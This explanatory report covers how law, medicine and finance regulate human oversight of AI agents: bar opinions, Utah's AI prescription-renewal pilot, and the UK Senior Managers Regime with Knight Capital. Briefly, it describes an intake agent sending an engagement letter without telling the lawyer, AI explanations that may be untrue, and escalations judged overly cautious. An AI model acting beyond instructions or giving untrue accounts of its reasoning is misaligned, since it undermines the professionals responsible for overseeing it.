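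Agents also create a confidentiality problem that a chatbot in a separate window does not. A firm may connect an agent to its email, calendar and client files, and the agent can then mix up information from different cases or send it to outsiders. The State Bar of California wants lawyers to limit this access, and forbids them from setting up an agent to send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review.

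In general, the more an agent can do by itself, the more the lawyer must do to ensure that professional judgement remains with the lawyer. Opinion 512 allows less checking of familiar tools, but firms tend to give an agent more autonomy as they come to trust it, which calls for more oversight. The guidance also requires lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates change it.

In a footnote, the State Bar's ethics committee bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the duty of competence. Its passage on Rule 5.3 covers policies and training for the people who use AI. So California expects lawyers to supervise an agent but doesn't class it as an assistant. A junior lawyer must refuse a supervisor's instruction to use an agent in a way that breaks the junior's own professional duties.

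### Oregon's intake agents

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), approved in February as Formal Opinion 2026-208, addresses agents through their supplier. It covers chatbots and agents that deal with prospective clients, for instance on a law firm's website, and allows lawyers to use them on certain conditions.

In the opinion's main example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of engaging a person as a client. The system creates one helper to collect information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the details in the firm's records. One of them might send the letter as a step toward the goal, without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, whether someone has become a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the lawyer could acquire a client, with all the duties that follow, without having read any of the exchange.

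The Oregon State Bar opinion applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the service. Lawyers have to ensure that the provider performs competently and protects confidential information, which may mean checking its references, security policies and even hiring practices. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), published in the Washington State Bar Association's *NWSidebar*, points out that the opinion requires lawyers to supervise the provider but does not treat the agent itself as an "assistant".

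That is a fair reading of most of the opinion, but vetting the supplier wouldn't have stopped the engagement letter. Even a secure product from a respectable company could have sent it, because the lawyer's own instruction set the goal. The Oregon State Bar seems to have recognised this. It advises alerting a responsible lawyer whenever the chatbot talks to someone, so that the lawyer can review the exchange promptly, though a footnote allows trained staff to do the review. The Bar also calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions, and gives Rule 5.3 as the reason. A lawyer who follows this advice is supervising the agent as well as its supplier.

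### Whether checking the final output is enough

California's State Bar has also proposed changes to the comments that explain its Rules of Professional Conduct, but not to the rules themselves (Dent, 2026, *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*). The State Bar's ethics committee approved a first draft in March 2026. Under the draft's comment on competence, a lawyer had to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client.

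Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, objected that this could not work for agents. Stephens is a director at Steno, which sells services to lawyers. An agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief and draft a response makes many decisions before it produces the final document. A lawyer who had to retrace them all would be redoing the work by hand, and the agent would save nothing. Stephens also asked who supervises an agent that runs overnight, and what adequate supervision could mean for software that works faster than people. One solution would be an exception for agents, under which thorough verification of the final output satisfies the lawyer's duties.

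The committee had already changed the sentence by the time the column appeared in July. The second draft, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires lawyers to exercise professional judgement about all aspects of using the technology, including inputs and outputs. The explicit duty to verify now concerns legal authorities that the lawyer cites to a court, a client or another party. This removes the suggestion that lawyers must verify every intermediate product, but it does not adopt the exception for final output. The proposals on candour and supervision did not change. The amendments are not in force, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comment again until 12 January 2027.

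The guidance that the State Bar did adopt partly answers Stephens. Under it, a competent lawyer must keep control of strategic decisions as well as catch invented material. Lawyers are responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Read literally, this would cover every decision, including each search an agent runs, and the objection would be right. But the guidance's stated aim is enough oversight to keep professional judgement with the lawyer, which suggests that the lawyer must make the decisions that call for such judgement and can leave the rest to the agent.

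Suppose an agent drafting a response to an opponent's brief considers five arguments and drops one, that the opponent sued too late, because two older cases went the other way. Every citation in the draft is real and supports the point it is cited for. A lawyer who checks them all has met the duty to verify but never learns about the dropped argument, which someone more experienced might have thought the strongest. Stephens concedes that checking only the end of a long chain of steps may miss errors in the middle.

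The lawyer can find this one without retracing the whole chain. Before drafting, the agent could stop and list the arguments it plans to use and those it has rejected, so that the lawyer can choose. Filevine recommends keeping "reasoning logs" of every autonomous action for a similar purpose. A log of which searches the agent ran and which cases it opened records events, but the agent's account of why it dropped an argument is only more generated text and may not be true.

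### California's ban on delegation

While the comments were still out for consultation, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). Lawyers will have to take reasonable steps to verify what generative AI produces. They also may not file any paper containing citations they have not personally verified, whether those came from AI, a paralegal or an old brief. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*, which discussed an earlier draft, such a rule could significantly change how firms prepare filings. A partner could no longer rely on a trusted associate to have read the cases, as LoDuca relied on Schwartz. The bill also requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI in documents submitted to a court (California Courts Newsroom, 2026, *Use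 AI?*).

Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* reports that Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. That is a reasonable description of the duty to verify, but the bill also provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Before the bill passed, Fraser (2026) pointed out in *California SB 574* that this is a flat prohibition, whereas other rules allow delegation under supervision. California courts have never defined the practice of law precisely, and a century-old definition includes preparing legal documents. Paralegals write first drafts for lawyers every day, but on a literal reading of the bill, a lawyer could not give the same work to an AI agent.

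Others read the ban more narrowly. The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted by Carolino, thinks AI may still help with research and drafting as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) predicts that lawyers will keep using AI as a tool. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs, although the prohibition does not contain the word "fully". AI-assisted work remains lawful on any of these readings. It is unclear whether a lawyer may let an agent plan and write a brief and then approve it. The State Bar's guidance permits this with meaningful supervision, but the statute may not.

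Florida may also rule out some work by agents even when a lawyer supervises them. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed Florida Bar opinion under which agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial) or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Negotiations and depositions are easy to recognise, but work that calls for a lawyer's judgement is as hard to define as the practice of law, since an agent that chooses which arguments to research has already exercised some judgement. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

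## Medicine: software that advises a clinician and software that prescribes

California has told its lawyers not to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, but Utah is testing whether doctors can delegate prescription renewals to an AI system. The system, made by the New York start-up Doctronic, has been handling renewals in the state since December 2025. Under Utah's plan, doctors approve every renewal at first and later review only a sample.

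Most clinical software only gives a doctor a suggestion, and the doctor decides what to do. US law regulates such software lightly as long as the doctor can check it.

### When advice software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a computer program can be one. The maker of a device answers to the FDA for its safety and, for riskier products, needs the agency's permission before selling it. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients, from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the exemption. A program has to meet four criteria:

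1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
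4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The fourth criterion is why the law can leave such software outside FDA regulation. If a doctor can check the advice, the doctor's licence and training protect the patient, so the FDA doesn't have to. Suppose a program advises a lower dose of a heart drug. If it also shows the kidney test behind the advice and the guideline it applied, the doctor can look at both and disagree. If a program displays only "risk: 83 percent", the doctor can't check how it reached that figure.

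Language models make this harder to judge, since the reasons they give may be untrue. A doctor can still compare a stated reason with the patient's record, which may be enough to show whether the advice is sound. But that comparison won't show what the model missed, such as an allergy on another page.

The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to do, so a program does not become a device when a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading it. Like the five-role scale, the test applies to the software's design and cannot show whether a user has stopped checking.

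Software for emergencies tends to fail the fourth criterion. If a program warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor has to act within minutes, with little time to examine the basis for the warning. The FDA therefore expects that the doctor will rely on the program, however well its warnings are explained, and treats it as a device. A doctor with 200 routine suggestions to review in a day may have just as little time for each one, but the statutory test does not depend on workload.

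In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption. Its 2022 guidance treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to list treatments that no doctor would choose. However, a doctor can accept a single recommendation with a click, without having to choose between options.

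The exemption covers advice to professionals. Software for patients or caregivers can still be a device, as the FDA's guidance confirms, and Doctronic's system talks to patients.

### How the system renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets the state suspend certain rules so that a company can test a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that both sides signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. Prescription renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

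The system may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal.

Suppose a patient in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and reads the dose. It then queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose.

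The system then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether they have had the blood tests required for it. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The system must escalate a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the answers suggest a complication. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

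On the five-role scale, the supervisor is a doctor, not the patient. The patient may never meet this doctor, who becomes less involved as the pilot goes on.

### Withdrawing human review in stages

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

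The company has described a slower start, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and about 10 percent after that (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, blood thinners and mental health drugs, so reviewing 250 in each would mean at least 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. Counting each category separately would also prevent the system from qualifying to renew blood thinners on its own after many easy allergy renewals.

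In both versions, passing a numerical threshold isn't enough to move the system to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the system must first show consistent safety in its current phase, but it doesn't specify what error rate would count as safe.

A monthly sample measures the system's error rate but does little to protect individual patients. If the system approved 1,000 renewals in a month and 20 were wrong, a 10 percent sample would turn up about two of them, probably after the patients had collected their drugs. The other 18 or so would go unnoticed unless a pharmacist or a patient reported them.

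### The 99.2 percent figure

Doctronic supported its application with a study comparing its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat. They agreed on the treatment plan in 496 cases (99.2 percent) but on the leading diagnosis in only 81 percent. Perrone (2026) pointed out in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that company scientists wrote the study and nobody had independently reviewed it.

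The gap between 81 and 99.2 percent suggests that the measure of treatment was easy to satisfy. In urgent care, two clinicians can disagree about which virus a patient has and still both recommend rest and fluids.

The figure is weak evidence about renewals because the two tasks are so different. An urgent-care patient describes a complaint. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug usually feels fine, and the doctor has to find out whether anything has changed since the last prescription. That may require a kidney test that the patient has forgotten or never had. A system can be excellent at interpreting complaints and still miss a problem that has no symptoms.

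Even a study of renewals would need to report more than an agreement rate. If doctors would renew 95 requests out of 100, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95 percent of the time, but it would wrongly approve the five they would turn down. The useful figure is how many of those five the system also turns down.

### Results from the pilot

In May, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

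Out of 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor accepted 66 of them and wanted more information on the other six. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* gives laboratory results as an example of this information. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI, which raised the agreement rate to 97 percent.

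That higher figure is biased in the software's favor because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 66 renewals that the first had accepted. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started its own review.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is far below the 72 percent in the state's figures, perhaps because many patients dropped out or asked for drugs not on the list. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If those reviews covered only the renewals that the AI completed,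 these 13 cases were a little over 2 percent of them.

Doctronic has said that there were no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. In its own analysis for the state, Doctronic classed the disagreements between the AI and the doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The state's page also reported that outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to trick it, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

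The pilot was still in phase one in August, so its safety record up to then reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors. A doctor could stop a bad renewal before the patient took anything, so the absence of harm can't show that the system would be safe without that doctor. The rate at which doctors disagreed with the system is better evidence, provided they were really checking its recommendations. Headlines in January about AI "autonomously" writing refills were premature, since a doctor had to authorise each one.

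### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

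Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told Perrone in a personal capacity that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, so a patient who can renew easily may miss that visit.

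Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the pilot a dangerous first step towards more autonomous medical practice, as Mole (2026) reported in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce stressed that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the system before launch. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Doctors do review every renewal in phase one, but the critics were mainly worried about what would follow. The American College of Physicians (ACP) acknowledged the reviews in its letter and objected to the goal of ending them.

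The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a better reply in May. It compared the AI with how renewals actually happen, which is often less carefully than the board described. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. Patients who stop taking their medicine also come to harm, and the office cited an estimate of about 125,000 resulting deaths a year in the United States.

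The comparison is fair, and the office acknowledged its limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. Even so, the office decided not to require access to patients' health records, partly because an estimated 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patients refuse both.

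The office justified this choice by saying that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum contradicts this by calling for a recent blood test before patients continue on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and for current laboratory values before the release of certain blood thinners. Nonalgorithmic names two more drugs on the list that need blood tests, levothyroxine for the thyroid and a combination drug for heart failure.

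Jaiswal and colleagues identify the underlying weakness in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An escalation rule can respond only to what the patient reports and what the pharmacy records contain. A patient whose kidneys are failing without symptoms can answer every question honestly and still pass.

Some of the criticism changed the pilot. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and Perrone reported in July that the state had taken a drug of this kind and several others off the list. The office also set up a joint working group with the medical board. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, replied less persuasively that the resistance came mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but their motives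 don't reduce the danger of prescribing without seeing a patient's kidney test.

### The rules that Utah waived

Utah normally treats prescribing without a licence as unlawful. In the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company follows the terms. The agreement also relaxes the rules for telehealth providers. For example, the AI service does not have to create a medical record and make it available to each patient, which could leave an injured patient without enough evidence.

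Another waiver protects doctors whose names still appear on prescriptions when the AI makes the decision. The division agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. An engineer who sealed a design they had not seen could lose their licence.

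The waiver is fair to a doctor who made no decision, but it also removes a professional forum, in Bovens's sense, without replacing it. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could end the agreement if the system performed badly, but there is no licence to suspend and nobody to call to a disciplinary hearing over a particular patient's renewal.

Under the agreement, people harmed by the system can still pursue any legal remedy they have in court, and the company must cover claims against the state offices that arise from its work.

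### Malpractice insurance for an AI system

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Nolan reported the company's claim that the policy holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor, but courts, not insurers, decide which standard applies. The policy can pay when the company is liable, so an injured patient doesn't have to rely on the start-up's own funds.

If a court applied a doctor's standard to the system, it would normally ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. If a competent doctor would have looked up the kidney test, the court would also have to decide whether the AI's lack of access to it is an excuse or is itself the fault.

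The insurance helps patients only if they can bring a claim, and Doctronic's terms of service tried to restrict their right to do so. According to the office's memorandum, the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

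The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. In late August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages, denied the relationship and sent disputes to individual arbitration. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, but a patient would first have to challenge them.

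### Who answers in each phase

The approving doctor is the clearest person to hold responsible, and the plan is to remove that approval.

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's review | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Every renewal, afterwards | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |
| Who can stop a wrong renewal in time? | The doctor, then the pharmacist | The pharmacist, or the doctor if the review is quick | The pharmacist |
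| Who answers for the decision? | The doctor who approved it, and Doctronic | Mainly Doctronic; the doctor answers for the later review | Doctronic |

In phase one, the doctor reviews requests and authorises them. This involves more than providing a name, so the waiver for named prescribers probably doesn't cover a careless review. A patient or the licensing division could ask that doctor why the renewal seemed safe.

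In phase two, the doctor can find a mistake and call the patient, but cannot stop the renewal from going out. The pharmacist becomes the last professional to see it before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic's proposal describes this as an additional layer of oversight, but the pharmacist has only the dispensing history and an AI label, and did not hear the patient's answers.

By phase three, most renewals go out without a doctor's review. Jaiswal and colleagues note that responsibility for an ordinary renewal follows a short line from a named clinician to a licensing board and an insurer, whereas here it runs through the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. In practice, only the developer both designed the system and controls it, so a claim would most naturally start there. The state chose when to end the reviews,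 but it has protected itself through the agreement.

### Federal regulators and other states

Doctronic and Utah argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the system meets the FDA's definition of a device. An exemption from device regulation is at least arguable in phase one, because a doctor receives each recommendation and can review its basis. That argument no longer applies in phase three, when the system acts on most of its recommendations without showing them to a professional. Withdrawing human review therefore weakens the case for leaving the software unregulated just as patients come to depend on it more.

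The FDA had taken no public action against the pilot by July. It told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot and was committed to encouraging innovation. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, and Bressman takes the bill as a sign that current law is at best unsettled.

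Bressman would prefer a licence for AI modelled on doctors' licences, with national standards, competence tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. That would restore some of what Utah waived, but a licensing body would still have to decide what losing a licence means for a company that can release a new version the next day.

Other states are moving in Utah's direction. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah added outside evaluators and more pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

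One of the new pilots goes beyond renewals. Nolla Health's system will issue first-time prescriptions for acne in a three-stage programme, according to Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026). With no earlier prescription to rely on, the system has to determine whether the patient needs the drug at all. For now, doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

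## Finance: named senior managers and AI agents

In the last phase of Utah's prescribing pilot, no licensed professional would answer for most renewals. British financial regulation aims to prevent that kind of gap by making a senior manager, named in advance, responsible for each area of a firm. That manager, such as the executive who runs a bank's savings business, may never see the individual decisions that staff or software make in that area.

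Holding a named senior manager responsible seems to suit AI agents, since the rules never required the manager to have done the work. But they were written on the assumption that the manager could ask the people who had done it.

### Reasonable steps

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to British banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out the areas they answer for.

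The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two grounds for action against a senior manager. The first is failing to take the steps that the regulators could reasonably expect to prevent or stop a breach in the manager's area. The second is breaking the conduct rules, which require managers to take reasonable steps to control their business effectively and keep it within the regulations.

On the first ground, the firm itself must have broken a rule, and the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Under Parliament's original legislation, managers would have had to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament replaced that provision in 2016.

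Neither ground requires the manager to do or check each piece of work. The conduct rules allow managers to delegate, as long as they choose an "appropriate person" and oversee the result effectively. A head of mortgages can therefore answer for 50,000 loans without having read any. The chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans on trust broke his profession's rules, but a senior manager in finance may rely on staff this way if the hiring, controls and checks were reasonable.

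The regulators have already applied this standard to a technology failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which disrupted every branch and locked many people out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It criticised him for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly, and for not obtaining enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

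The delegation rule doesn't quite fit AI agents, because software is not an "appropriate person". The most sensible reading is probably that the manager delegates to the staff who run the agent, and that the agent is part of the business the manager must control. On that reading, using an agent doesn't reduce the manager's responsibility.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, came out on 6 July 2026 and drew on responses from firms and consumer groups, focus groups and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. A fifth of those surveyed said they would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within preset goals, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults.

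The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks. In most early deployments, the human was still an operator or collaborator, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026).

The Mills Review applied the scale of five human roles to the Senior Managers Regime. It concluded that the regime works well while people are operators, collaborators or consultants, but comes under pressure once they become approvers or observers. In remarks quoted by Health & Protection, Mills explained that the framework was designed for decisions that people make and other people approve, with clear lines of accountability to named individuals.

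The Review gave two main reasons for the pressure. One is opacity, meaning people can't see how a system reached its result. A manager can ask an employee why they refused a loan and check the answer against the file. But an AI agent may have combined hundreds of details in a way nobody can trace, and its explanation may be untrue.

A system's performance can also change after launch, which is known as model drift. A model that was good at spotting customers in financial difficulty may get worse at it when rents rise sharply, because customers no longer behave like those in its training data. The manager who approved it may have had excellent test results that no longer reflect how it performs.

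Both problems make it harder for managers to show "meaningful human control" and can make it unclear which manager is responsible. If a savings agent starts making bad choices, the cause could be the product team's instructions, an update from the technology department or a limit set by the risk department. A different senior manager may be responsible for each. TLT, another law firm, reports that the Review called this an "emerging pressure point" rather than a failure of the regime.

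The Review's confidence about the consultant's role is a little surprising, since the AI already chooses the method there. But Kirk, Toms and colleagues, in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, group this role with those in which AI "merely supports human decisions". The best defence of the grouping is that a consultant takes part during the work and so learns what questions came up, while an approver may see only the finished proposal. But if the agent consults its user on minor points and settles the important ones alone, the manager is no better placed than if the user were an approver.

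### Clearer guidance but no new manager

As Kirk and colleagues report, the Review suggested that the FCA give clearer guidance on the reasonable steps it expects from senior managers. It also called for better tools for testing systems before and after launch, so that managers have evidence that they took those steps. No respondent to the Review argued for changing the accountability model itself.

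The Review did not propose a new senior manager role for AI. Such a role could help when an agent works across several departments, because one person could follow it through all of them. But a head of AI might give the head of savings an excuse to stop asking what the savings agent does. Firms already have senior managers for operations, technology and risk, so they can assign responsibility for an agent by updating existing statements of responsibilities.

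Some firms and other stakeholders told the FCA that it was too burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand them. The objection is persuasive if understanding means following a model's internal calculations, which even its developers can't always do, but much weaker if it means knowing what the agent may do, where it tends to fail and how staff would notice a failure.

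The FCA took roughly that approach in a 24 November statement on AI agents. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks the systems create, and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it.

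The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision, talks with the industry and the FCA's own testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the collection covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for more than this in January. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, covering the level of assurance that senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

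Opinions differ on how much the guide settled. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations. The lawyer David Rundle argued that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Examples have an advantage over a fixed checklist, because a reasonable step for a budgeting chatbot may be far too little for an agent that moves money. But a manager whose system resembles none of the examples still has to guess what the FCA would consider reasonable.

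The regime may also change, because a Financial Services and Markets Bill would remove some of its more prescriptive requirements. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords and that final approval was expected by the end of the year.

### Algorithmic trading and Knight Capital

Financial firms have supervised autonomous machines for decades. Trading algorithms decide when to buy and sell shares, often in a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange.

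The rule requires a broker to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer whose algorithm is trading.

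The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The certification covers the controls that limit all trades, not any particular trade.

Many firms also have a kill switch, which stops an algorithm or cancels its open orders. The term doesn't appear in the market access rule, but in 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision, advised firms to be able to disable an algorithm quickly. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately.

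Knight Capital, a large American broker, had many of these protections on paper when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until another part of the program reported that the customer's order was complete. The SEC's order of October 2013 gives the following sequence:

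| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code in place |
| 2005 | Knight moves the part of the program that counts completed shares and does not retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of the router's eight servers; nobody checks the eighth |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention a Power Peg error, but nobody acts on them |
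| 9:30 am | The market opens, and new orders activate Power Peg on the eighth server |
| The next 45 minutes | The router turns 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades |

The new code reused an old software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. On seven servers the switch started the new function, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer received the signal to stop. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

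Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within days, and another company took it over the following year.

The account that received the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to react but not for an automatic limit to block further orders. Knight's main tool for monitoring its exposure relied on people watching it and sent no automatic alerts.

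The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. It found that Knight lacked adequate controls on orders, on installing new code and on responding to emergencies. It also faulted the chief executive's certification for 2012, which stated that Knight had processes for complying with the rule but did not certify that its controls complied. The fine was less than 3 percent of the loss. Under the British regime, the regulators could have investigated the senior manager responsible for the router as well as the firm.

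### What carries over to AI agents

Automatic limits carry over best to AI agents. A bank can set a transfer limit outside the agent, so that the payment system refuses any transfer above it, whatever reasons the agent gives. The requirement that the broker control its own limits is useful for the same reason, because a limit doesn't constrain an agent that can change it.

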